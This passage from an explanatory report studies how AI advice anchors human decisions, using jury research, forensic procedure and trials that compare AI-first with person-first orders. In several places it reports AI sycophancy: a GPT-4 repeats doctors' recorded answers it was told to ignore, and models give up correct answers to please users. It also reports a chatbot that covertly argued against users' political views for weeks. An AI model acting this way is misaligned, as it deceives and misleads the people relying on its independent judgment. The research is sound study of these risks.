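The dispute is clearest over an experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers reasoned that if people start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it, more time should allow more adjustment. Online workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to predict whether a student would pass a course, with an AI's prediction on the screen. The researchers had reversed some of the AI's predictions to make them wrong, and workers with more time disagreed with those predictions more often. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence that time reduces anchoring.

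Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that the workers had good reason to trust the AI. The researchers told them it was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match, but it was 58% accurate in the test. Collins regards the AI's prediction as information that the workers weighed according to what they had heard about it. Disagreement is also a poor measure of adjustment, since a worker may accept the AI's answer unless something looks wrong. By Collins's reading of the confidence intervals, the effect of time was barely statistically significant.

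Their second experiment strengthens the objection. Workers without the AI did better than the others on cases the AI got wrong, but much worse on cases it got right. According to Collins, every condition that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Collins adds that in a meta-analysis of 106 studies, people working with AI usually did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, which often means they changed good advice for the worse.

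Collins is right that agreement alone can't establish bias, and Rastogi and colleagues' own model helps show why. In it, a reader multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence and by that of the AI's answer, with the second ratio raised to a power β. A Bayesian reader has β = 1, and anchoring means β above 1.

Suppose that the file leaves the lay member at 1 to 3 that the tenant caused the stain, and that an AI known to be 85% accurate blames the tenant. The AI's likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A Bayesian member ends at 1.9 to 1, or 65%. A member with β = 1.5 ends at 82%. Both now agree with the AI, so a yes-or-no answer can't distinguish them, but a probability can. If the AI's real accuracy is 58%, the Bayesian answer is only 32%, and anyone who has heard "85%" will be badly wrong without any fault in their reasoning. (This treats the AI's answer as independent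 of the file, which the brief isn't.)

When people don't know how accurate the AI is, there is no single correct answer to compare them with, as Kovach and colleagues point out. An experiment that separates sensible reliance from anchoring therefore has to start by telling participants the AI's true accuracy and letting them confirm it in practice cases. It also needs cases with known answers, judgments on a numerical scale and a group that never sees the AI. The researchers can then change one thing at a time:

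| Change | If people weigh the AI sensibly | If the AI's answer anchors them |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same brief before the file instead of after it | No difference | Judgments differ |
| Raise the AI's true and stated accuracy from 60% to 90% | They follow it much more | They follow it about as much as before |
| Replace its figure with an openly random one | They ignore it | They still move towards it |

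The first change tests for an order effect and is the most useful for anyone designing a procedure, because the AI's accuracy can't explain the result. Experiments that compare AI-first with person-first procedures come close to this test. The investment and film experiments show how much damage wrong advice can do, which a designer also needs to know. But they didn't vary the order, so they don't show how much of that damage comes from anchoring.

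### Risk scores in real courts

Some judges already receive a recommendation from an algorithm before they decide. US courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review research on these scores in *Man and Machine* (2026) and conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

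The best evidence is a field trial with 1,891 cases, in which judges saw a risk assessment in only some of the cases. When they saw it, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they wrongly released or wrongly restricted people about as often as without it. The 70% by itself is weak evidence that the assessment influenced judges, since they would often have reached the same decision anyway. The similar error rates don't rule out influence either, because the assessment could have improved some decisions and worsened others.

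A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time, the opposite of what you would expect if judges were growing dependent on it.

These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that a chatbot moved choices by 50 points. One likely reason for the difference is the limited accuracy of the courtroom tools. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, six common pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73, so a judge who often overrides them may be acting sensibly. Judges also have information that the score leaves out, hear from both sides, and weigh aims unrelated to prediction, such as punishment. They see the same tool repeatedly and can learn when to distrust it. The investors, by contrast, made one decision with one adviser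 and had little reason to have an opinion of their own.

A risk score also contains no argument. It can act as an anchor, but it can't present a defendant's history as a story or explain away an awkward fact. An older bail study in the same review found that judges relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation, although prosecutors may have asked for what they expected judges to grant. A conversational AI can argue for an outcome as a prosecutor does, on any question, and can respond to a judge's particular doubt, which is a reason to expect it to have more influence than a score.

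Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review doesn't cover AI that summarises documents or drafts decisions, and the field trial tested a simple points-based tool. The court results are probably still the better guide for an experienced adjudicator who hears both parties and handles hundreds of similar disputes. The lay member on the deposit panel, reading a fluent brief about carpets for the first time, has more in common with the investors, at least until the other two members begin discussing the case.

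## Whether later discussion undoes the first push

Several later events could undo the effect of reading the AI's brief first. The other two members of the deposit panel may notice something the brief left out and change the lay member's mind. The tenant might also send a reply some days later, or the lay member might go back to the AI and argue with it. Group discussion is the best studied of these, because researchers have been comparing jurors' early votes with their verdicts since the 1950s.

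### From first vote to verdict

*Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, both real and simulated. The verdict that most jurors favour at the start becomes the jury's verdict about 90% of the time. Majorities for acquittal prevail more often than majorities for conviction. In a meta-analysis of twelve studies, juries that began with two-thirds favouring acquittal acquitted in 94% of cases, while those that began with two-thirds favouring conviction convicted in 67%. That conviction rate ranged from 0% to 100% across the studies, so a lot depends on the case.

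Devine and colleagues also combined the results for six-person juries:

| First split, guilty to not guilty | Convicted | Acquitted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–1 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 4–2 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 3–3 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 2–4 | 3% | 79% | 17% |

Juries that started 4–2 convicted three times as often as those that started 3–3. So if an AI's brief changes one person's mind before the discussion, that change may survive the discussion and affect the result. But some of the difference must come from the evidence, since a case that persuades four jurors is likely to persuade a fifth. The first vote also often reflects some discussion already. In one study, 35% of juries discussed the case at length before their first vote.

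Majorities seem to win partly because they produce more arguments. In a 1984 experiment, Garold Stasser and colleagues set up juries with a two-thirds majority and had two members of that majority argue for the other side. Jurors' opinions then followed the number of arguments for each verdict rather than the original vote count. An AI's brief gives its readers arguments they can repeat in later discussion.

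Voting order can add to the pressure. In evenly split juries that voted before any discussion, a juror who favoured acquittal but voted after three votes for guilt was five times as likely to switch as jurors who all voted at once. Jurors' recommendations for damages also depended on whether the amounts named before theirs had been rising or falling, especially after five minutes of discussion. A lay member who opens the discussion by reading out the AI's 600 could influence colleagues who have never seen the brief.

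Waters and Hans (2009) argue in *A Jury of One* that deliberation has more effect than the 90% figure suggests. They analysed questionnaires from nearly 3,500 jurors in felony trials at four large US courts. Twenty per cent said they began leaning towards one side only during deliberation, compared with 9% during the opening statements. But more than a third said they would have reached a different verdict from their jury's if they had decided alone. Waters and Hans acknowledge that some of these jurors may have been reporting the opinion they held before deliberating, but jurors who vote together still have not necessarily persuaded each other.

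### News stories before a trial

Pretrial publicity, the news coverage jurors see before a trial, resembles the AI's brief because it reaches people before the evidence and is often slanted. Experiments on it compare jurors who saw the coverage with jurors who didn't, so they don't test for an order effect, but they can show whether discussion reduces an early bias.

Devine and colleagues report a correlation of 0.16 between negative coverage and judgments of guilt, from a meta-analysis of 44 studies of individual mock jurors. If half of all jurors convicted, a correlation of that size would mean that 58% of those who had seen the coverage convicted, compared with 42% of the rest. The communication scholar Jon Bruschke thinks the idea of a strong publicity effect is massively overstated, according to Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*.

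*The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a meta-analysis of 98 effects, found that the size of the effect depended on whether researchers measured individual jurors or whole juries, so the juror figure can't simply be applied to a panel. Devine and colleagues list only five studies of whole juries, most of them small, though all five found some bias. In one, 31% of juries that had seen emotional coverage convicted, compared with 11% of those that had not. The researchers concluded that deliberation had exaggerated the bias.

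In 1999 Norbert Kerr and colleagues found that deliberation practically eliminated the bias when the prosecution's case was weak, but increased it when the case was moderately strong. A plausible reason is that a weak case gives jurors plenty of arguments against the coverage, while a stronger one gives more arguments to those who already lean towards guilt.

It also matters whether everyone saw the same coverage. *What Drives a Jury’s Deliberation?* (2022) analysed the discussions of 63 mock juries. Jurors' discussion of the trial evidence favoured the prosecution when all of them had read stories critical of the defendant, and the defence when all had read stories critical of the victim.

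Mixing people with different starting views helps only partly. Palo Alto University summarises an experiment in which juries could reach less biased decisions if their members had seen coverage with different slants. But jurors who had seen no coverage picked up the bias of those who had. Talking to people with other biases also did little to correct jurors' memory errors or slanted interpretations of the evidence, so a panel might reach a fairer decision while its members still misremember the evidence.

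Discussion may correct a push towards conviction better than a push towards acquittal. *Bias in the eye of the beholder*, from Palo Alto University, describes an experiment in which jurors who had read stories against the defendant became less likely to convict during deliberation. Their final verdicts did not differ detectably from those of jurors who had read nothing. Stories against the prosecution had a more lasting effect and, on mixed juries, influenced people who had not read them. When everyone had read such stories, the University of South Florida reports, the juries acquitted every time. The difference is probably due partly to the high standard of proof in criminal trials, and there is no strong reason to expect it to protect the tenant.

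Telling people to disregard what they have read does not reliably work. *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions* (2024) reports that many jurors believe they can ignore pretrial publicity and many judges believe they can help jurors do so, but both are typically wrong.

### Three people who read the same brief

Suppose each member of the deposit panel, working alone, is right about who caused the stain in 70% of cases, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right when all three members are right or when exactly two are:

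0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The panel is right 78.4% of the time, more often than any of its members. If all three instead adopt the conclusion of an AI brief that is right 70% of the time, they are all wrong in the same cases, so the panel is right 70% of the time and gains nothing from having three members.

Real readers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose each member follows the brief half the time, independently of the others, and otherwise relies on their own judgment. When the brief is right, each member is right 85% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7). When it is wrong, each is right 35% of the time (0.5 × 0.7).

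| Use of the brief | Each member is right | Majority is right | Majority is right when the brief is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 70% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Each member follows it half the time | 70% | 74.2% | 28.2% |
| Everyone always follows it | 70% | 70% | 0% |

In this example, the panel loses most of its ability to catch the AI's mistakes even though the brief makes no individual member less accurate. A designer who tested people one at a time would not detect this loss.

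Agreement also becomes weaker evidence. Three members who agree independently are right 93% of the time (0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027)), compared with 70% for three who agree because they have all adopted the brief, though both groups may feel equally confident.

A more accurate brief can make up for the loss of independence. If the brief is right 80% of the time and everyone follows it, the panel does slightly better than three people working alone. If only one member follows it and the other two work without it, the majority is right 82.6% of the time, provided that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. These figures assume that members vote before they talk. The publicity experiments suggest that in a discussion, the member who read the brief would pass some of its slant on to the others.

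Discussion cannot supply a fact that nobody in the group knows. If the brief leaves out the carpet's age and all three members rely on the brief, then however long they talk, they cannot work out what the carpet was worth.

### An opposing message that arrives later

If the tenant's reply reaches the panel two weeks after the brief, the brief's effect has had time to fade. In experiments published in 2010, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed people competing messages about a policy days or weeks apart. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. But people who processed the information deliberately, forming an opinion as they read, had more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message.

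Suppose the brief raises the award by 100 and the tenant's letter lowers it by 100. If the panel reads both in one sitting and order makes no difference, the two effects cancel. If 40% of the brief's effect survives until the letter arrives, the award ends up 60 lower than if the panel had read neither. If 90% survives, because the members settled on an opinion when they read the brief, the award ends up 10 lower. The belief-adjustment model also predicts that the last argument has more influence, but because people overreact to it, even when they remember the first one well.

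The recency effect that mock jurors showed within a single sitting can also appear in debates between AIs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had AI debaters present their arguments simultaneously, because earlier work had found that taking turns can bias the judge towards whoever speaks second.

Chong and Druckman's participants had to read whatever the researchers gave them. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) instead let people choose their own information over time in an experiment on health care policy. These people kept the opinion they had formed from the first framing and rejected the later one, much as people did when researchers repeated the first framing several times. Druckman and colleagues suggest that such stable opinions often come from a biased search for information.

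A tenant who asks a chatbot about the carpet and then looks for more information can search this way. The deposit panel has to read the tenant's letter, so it is more like the audience in the earlier experiments.

### How long an AI's influence lasts

An opinion that an AI has changed may drift back even if nobody replies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed up 2,782 people five to ten months after conversations about UK policy. The AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Most of the AI's effect disappeared,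 though it lasted at least as well as the humans'.

People often keep using the same AI after it has influenced them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied this by paying US voters to use a chatbot platform built for the study for everyday tasks. In the third week, the chatbot gave some users a positive view of social media and others a balanced one. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Three weeks later, 60% of the shift (0.101 standard deviations) remained, even though users had kept using the platform for other purposes.

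The chatbot then spent eight weeks covertly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single conversation that openly tried to persuade. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the covert effect building up, probably mainly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40% of users in the covert group never saw universal basic income mentioned.

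Timing exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right afterwards, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. The open conversation is the better comparison for someone who asks an AI about a stained carpet, because that person raised the subject and wants to hear about it.

If the panel signs its award the same afternoon, the first argument's influence won't fade in time to help the tenant. Fading also doesn't really correct errors, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

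### Arguing with the same AI

A lay member who doubts the 600 can ask the AI to defend it. The AI might then stick to a wrong answer, or it might give up a right one to please the user.

Models rarely change their answers when other models challenge them. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), they kept their initial option through a debate in 92% to 97% of cases. Telling the challenger to disagree made little difference: models switched in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in an ordinary debate. However, one model's endorsement of its earlier position fell from 6.76 to 5.54 under forced disagreement, more than twice the drop in an ordinary debate. A lay member could easily mistake this weaker endorsement for a change of answer.

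A human who challenges the AI may get a different response, because models tend to agree with their users. The AI did so in Maier and colleagues' charity experiment, but participants there were choosing how much to give, so the experiment doesn't show how often an AI abandons a correct answer when someone objects.

An AI's retreat may also be weak evidence of who is right. Suppose the AI withdraws its figure after an objection in 60% of cases where the figure was wrong and 50% of cases where it was right. The likelihood ratio of a withdrawal is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. A lay member who thought there was a 30% chance that the 600 was wrong should raise that to only 34%. If the AI almost never withdraws, a refusal is equally uninformative. A designer can find both rates by giving the AI cases with known answers and objecting every time.

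The content of the objection is more useful than the AI's reaction to it. An objection like "the carpet was nine years old" gives the AI a reason to recalculate and the lay member something to check, while "Are you sure?" adds no information. But someone who has read only the brief about neglect doesn't know the carpet's age, and accurate answers about the cleaning bill won't change the original framing.

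A longer conversation may also make people more certain without making them more accurate. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that discussing an issue increased people's certainty in their position whether or not their opinion had changed.

### When to expect a correction

These are predictions for a designer to test, since most of the evidence about discussion comes from juries without AI:

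| What happens later | Correction is likely if | Correction is unlikely if |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion with others | Some members have not read the brief, and the file contains strong arguments against it | Everyone has read the same brief, or most already accept its conclusion |
| An opposing message | It arrives shortly before the decision and people have to read it | People have already settled on an opinion, or choose what to read next |
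| More conversation with the same AI | The user brings up a fact that the first answer omitted | The user only expresses doubt |
| Nothing except the passing of time | The decision is months away | The decision is the same day |

The most useful person on the deposit panel may be a member who opened the file without reading the brief and noticed the words "carpet marked". If the other two already accept the brief's account, that member starts out outnumbered two to one. Stasser and colleagues' experiment suggests that good new arguments can still win, but the odds are poor. Six-person juries with the same two-to-one majority for conviction acquitted only 20% of the time, even though their dissenters could appeal to a much stricter standard of proof.

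## Remedy one: asking for the person's view first

In a person-first procedure, every member of the deposit panel reads the file and records a view before seeing the AI's brief, so any of them might notice the words "carpet marked". People clearly judge better before they see a wrong AI answer than after. It is much less certain whether they also reach better final decisions, since they still read the AI's answer eventually.

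### What to record and who may see it

For the deposit panel, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The AI writes its brief from the file alone, and the software stores it without showing it to anyone.
2. The lay member reads the file and fills in a short form.
3. The software locks the form, so that any later change is visible as a change.
4. The lay member reads the brief.
5. The lay member gives a final answer and, if it differs from the form, a reason.

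| Entry on the form | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 60% likely that the tenant caused the stain | Shows how far the brief moves the member |
| Amount | 300 | Gives the panel a figure that the AI's 600 hasn't influenced |
| Confidence | Low: anything from 150 to 450 seems possible | Helps the member decide how readily to give way |
| Reasons | Plant-pot outline in the photograph; "carpet marked" in the inventory | Gives the member facts to look for in the brief |
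| Open questions | How old is the carpet? | Reveals what the file hasn't settled |

In experiments on person-first procedures, participants are mostly asked for a verdict and sometimes for their confidence. The argument for also recording their reasons and open questions comes from the earlier evidence about framing, where the main danger was that the brief left out a fact.

The member should fill in the form after reading the evidence. A figure written down before then would be a guess, and the member might stick to it. The AI shouldn't see the form until it has finished its brief, because language models tend to agree with their users.

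Trial research doesn't settle how recording a person's view first will affect their final view. Interim judgments increased the influence of later evidence in some experiments and made people hold on to their initial belief in others.

### How forensic laboratories do it

Forensic examiners have a similar problem. A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene (the trace) with a suspect's print (the reference sample). After studying the suspect's print, the examiner may start to see its features in a smudged trace. The examiner needs the suspect's print for the comparison, so the laboratory can't withhold it, but it can delay showing it.

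Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, set out a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner analyses the trace, documents the findings and states a level of confidence in them, all before seeing the reference sample. An older version of the procedure then allowed unlimited changes as long as the examiner documented them. Dror and colleagues wanted tighter limits, since documenting a change makes bias easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. They suggested several options:

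- a cap on the number of changes
- permission to add findings but not to delete any
- free revision of tentative findings, with a blind review by another examiner, or an outright ban, for changes to confident ones

They also thought that a large number of low-confidence findings should serve as a warning. In such cases, several examiners might analyse the trace independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the reference sample.

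According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly because it had wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. An official inquiry had pointed to circular reasoning in that case.

A later version of the method covers everything an expert receives. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that the expert starts with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert studies the disputed document before the suspect's handwriting, and a pathologist examines the body before reading about the circumstances. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) offers laboratories a worksheet for applying the method. In the deposit file, the rule would put the photographs and the inventory first, then the invoice, then the two letters, and the AI's brief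 last.

Software output can bias a comparison much as seeing a suspect's print can. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates. They judged a candidate as looking more like the perpetrator when they believed the software had given that candidate a high match score, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. All the candidates were presumably innocent, but 74% of participants in this task identified one of them as the perpetrator.

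The forensic precedent shows that a person-first rule is workable in professional work. It is weaker evidence that the rule improves decisions, because Dror and colleagues argued for their procedure without testing it. An experienced examiner's first look at a trace is also probably worth more than a lay member's first guess about a carpet.

### Two experiments with mock judgments

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the two orders directly. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three criminal cases. The seven witness statements in each case all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third, and participants did not know how accurate it was.

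Everyone performed the same two tasks. In one, they chose a high, medium or low probability of guilt with no AI assessment on the screen. In the other, they saw the AI's assessment and either confirmed or changed it. The person-first group began with their own judgment and the AI-first group began with the AI's assessment. These are the percentages who were right when they judged without the AI on the screen:

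| | Person-first group, before seeing the AI | AI-first group, after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (one case) | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| AI right (correct on both of two cases) | 35.1% | 63.2% |

The two groups can be compared fairly only after both have seen the AI's advice. The person-first group had received none at this point, so the striking contrast between the groups isn't an order effect.

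The person-first group lost most of its advantage after seeing the AI's wrong assessment, with the share giving the right answer falling from 66.2% to 43.2%. In the AI-first group, 34.2% were right while the assessment was on the screen. Chance could explain the remaining difference, which is even smaller if we use the AI-first group's final answers, given a moment later, when 36.8% were right.

Of the 74 people in the person-first group, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong assessment. Another 32 gave the right answer, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". Wrong advice seems to have made people doubt a good answer more often than it persuaded them of a bad one. On a panel that sets an amount, the same reaction could look like splitting the difference between the landlord and the tenant.

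The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, with the AI wrong in three of them. Agudo and colleagues removed the ambiguous statements and asked for the judgment on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100 (high). These are the average ratings:

| AI's assessment | Witnesses point to | Person-first, before seeing the AI | AI-first, after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Innocence | 18.1 | 28.2 |
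| Wrong | Guilt | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Right | Innocence | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Right | Guilt | 77.8 | 81.3 |

Wrong advice moved ratings by 9 or 10 points in the wrong direction, even in cases that were meant to be obvious. Ratings were slightly better after right advice, but chance could explain both gaps. The large benefit of right advice in the first experiment didn't reappear, perhaps because the easier cases left less room for improvement.

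After seeing the AI's wrong assessments, 31.3% of the person-first group and 29.5% of the AI-first group judged all three of those cases correctly. With about 130 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point difference, but the results show no sign of one. Agudo and colleagues conclude that asking for the person's judgment first is advisable but doesn't protect the final decision from a later AI error. They suggest having someone else examine any discrepancy between the person and the AI.

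Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with results more favourable to asking for the person's view first. Green and Chen found in 2019 that people predicting whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested were most accurate when they made a judgement both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered first did better and followed it less than those who saw its answer first, although many still followed it.

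### Clinicians with the AI first or second

The AI in the mock cases was wrong a third of the time. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with an AI that was better than its users in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy US doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Examiners who didn't know which procedure a doctor had followed scored the answers.

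The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Doctors in the AI-first group could use it from the start. Doctors in the person-first group first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and kept or revised those answers.

| Procedure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Person-first, after seeing the AI | 82% |
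| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the person-first group's first answers, and both procedures clearly improved on it. The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from an advantage of about 2 points for person-first to one of nearly 8 points for AI-first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, AI-first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher, but Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as exploratory.

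Recording a person's answer before they consult the AI also lets researchers count how often it gets worse afterward. In the person-first group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor consulted the AI and fell in 12.

Another experiment with physicians favoured the opposite order. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians diagnosed most accurately when they received AI advice after making their own initial diagnosis, less accurately when they received it together with the clinical information, and least accurately with no advice. Those who diagnosed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly, were better at telling right advice from wrong, and gained more from good advice that contradicted them. The researchers asked the physicians to think aloud, which may have led them all to reason more carefully than they would on a busy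 ward.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) had compared the two orders earlier, with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. The radiologists who recorded a provisional decision before seeing the AI's findings considered its advice less useful.

The quality of the AI may explain why the results with physicians conflict. Everett and colleagues' AI scored 12 points higher than unaided doctors, so a doctor who anchored on it would usually have benefited. Asking for the person's view first is more attractive when the AI makes errors that the person can catch, and a designer can calculate how many such errors would justify it. The two procedures in the trial also differed in more than order, because the AI in the person-first group had read the doctor's answers.

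### When the AI repeats the recorded view

Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently and to disregard the doctor's answers. They later checked 58 cases, half from each group and matched by case. All three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of the person-first cases and 3% of the AI-first cases. All the recommended next steps matched in 52% of the person-first cases and 24% of the AI-first cases.

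Such a large difference between groups working on the same cases is hard to explain just by a good doctor and a good AI often agreeing. The sample is small, and the 3% is one case out of 29, but the AI seems to have been influenced by answers it was told to ignore. This sycophancy towards the recorded view undermines the reason for consulting the AI.

Suppose the lay member is right about who caused the stain in 65% of cases, and the AI, working independently, is right in 80%. If the AI agrees with the member, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the member's view is now 88% likely to be right. Suppose instead that the AI sees the form and simply repeats the member's verdict half the time:

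- if the member is right, the AI agrees in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of cases
- if the member is wrong, the AI agrees in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of cases

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the member's view is only 74% likely to be right. A member who doesn't know about the copying will still feel 88% sure. The AI also catches half as many mistakes, contradicting a wrong verdict in 40% of cases instead of 80%.

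People rarely question an AI that agrees with them. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 lay people to choose a diagnosis for a described patient and rate their confidence. A recorded voice then gave a scripted AI recommendation. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted it and in 1.2% when the AI agreed. Agreement raised their confidence, while contradiction barely changed it. The researchers didn't score the diagnoses for correctness, so we can't tell whether the changes were improvements. But if the AI has copied a person's mistake, the person is likely to become more confident in it. Rosbach and colleagues observed this among their pathologists and call it false confirmation.

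Sycophancy can be hard to notice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several forms besides open agreement. A model may leave out a relevant concern because raising it would be uncomfortable, or match the user's certainty when the evidence doesn't justify it. So an AI that reads "90% sure" on the form may write a more confident brief. It may also say nothing about the carpet's age if the member has already blamed the tenant.

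Since telling the AI to disregard the person's view didn't work reliably, the safer remedy is to keep that view from the AI. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests, as an untested idea, starting with a neutral prompt and recording the clinician's and the model's judgments independently before sharing either. The deposit software can keep the person's view from the AI by generating the brief before the form exists. Someone using an ordinary chatbot can write their view on paper, open a new conversation and ask "Who probably caused this stain?" instead of "The tenant caused this stain, right?" The AI in Maier and colleagues' charity experiment also gave different advice when it was given no preference to agree with.

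The AI can safely see the form only after its own answer is final. It can then list where the two views differ. Everett and colleagues' system offered this kind of comparison, with a comment on each diagnosis.

A designer can also measure how easily the AI changes its answer to agree with a person. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) starts with questions that a model answers correctly, even when the answer options are swapped. The researchers then state a wrong opinion and count how often the model changes its answer. The deposit panel could run a similar test by having the AI write briefs on the same files with no form, with a form blaming the tenant and with a form clearing the tenant, then checking whether the conclusion changes.

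### Whether people cling to what they wrote

The main objection to asking for the person's view first is entrenchment, meaning that people who have committed to an answer defend it against better advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest collection of evidence, reanalysing ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgment, people adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own right answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time overall, this caution caused more errors than it prevented.

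These percentages don't prove that recording an answer makes people stubborn, because Berger and colleagues didn't compare asking the person first with showing the AI's answer first. Someone who rejects the AI's answer after writing down their own might also have rejected it if it had come first. Professionals seem to undervalue AI in general. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight relative to their own information, and that the predictions didn't improve their performance on average.

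Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) compared the two procedures in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In one experiment, 86 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right in 92.5% of cases. In some blocks, the AI's answer appeared with the photographs. In others, people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. When it did, they kept their own answer 83.85% of the time if they had been right and 40.83% of the time if they had been wrong.

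The 40.83% looks like entrenchment, but the totals suggest otherwise:

| Share of all decisions | AI shown with the photographs | Own decision first, AI shown on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, against a right AI answer | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Wrong, same as a wrong AI answer | 2.12% | 2.82% |
| Right | 92.30% | 93.17% |

People overruled correct AI answers less often when they had decided before seeing them. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept a large share of their wrong answers, but disagreements were rare, and they would probably have overruled the AI in many of the same cases if they had seen its answer at the start. Being told "the AI disagrees" may also have prompted a second look that people didn't take when the AI's answer was visible from the start. Kokje and colleagues conclude from their experiments as a whole that delaying advice reduces overreliance but increases underreliance.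 The totals in this experiment show the opposite, though overall accuracy didn't differ reliably between the procedures.

The rate of shared mistakes was slightly higher because the software showed the AI's view only when it differed from the person's. In 1.92% of all decisions, the person had independently made the same mistake as the AI, so the software displayed nothing and the person had no reason to reconsider. Any design that shows the AI's view only on disagreement will let such errors pass unnoticed.

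Entrenchment may do more harm when people find the task hard. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a visual pattern. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, and only 49.8% after seeing the answer of an AI described as about 76% accurate. In a separate experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer from the start. The AI was right on 60% of the puzzles, and these people averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what else the screen showed. They came much closer to the AI's accuracy than the people who had answered first. The two experiments used different people and different puzzles, so the comparison is only suggestive.

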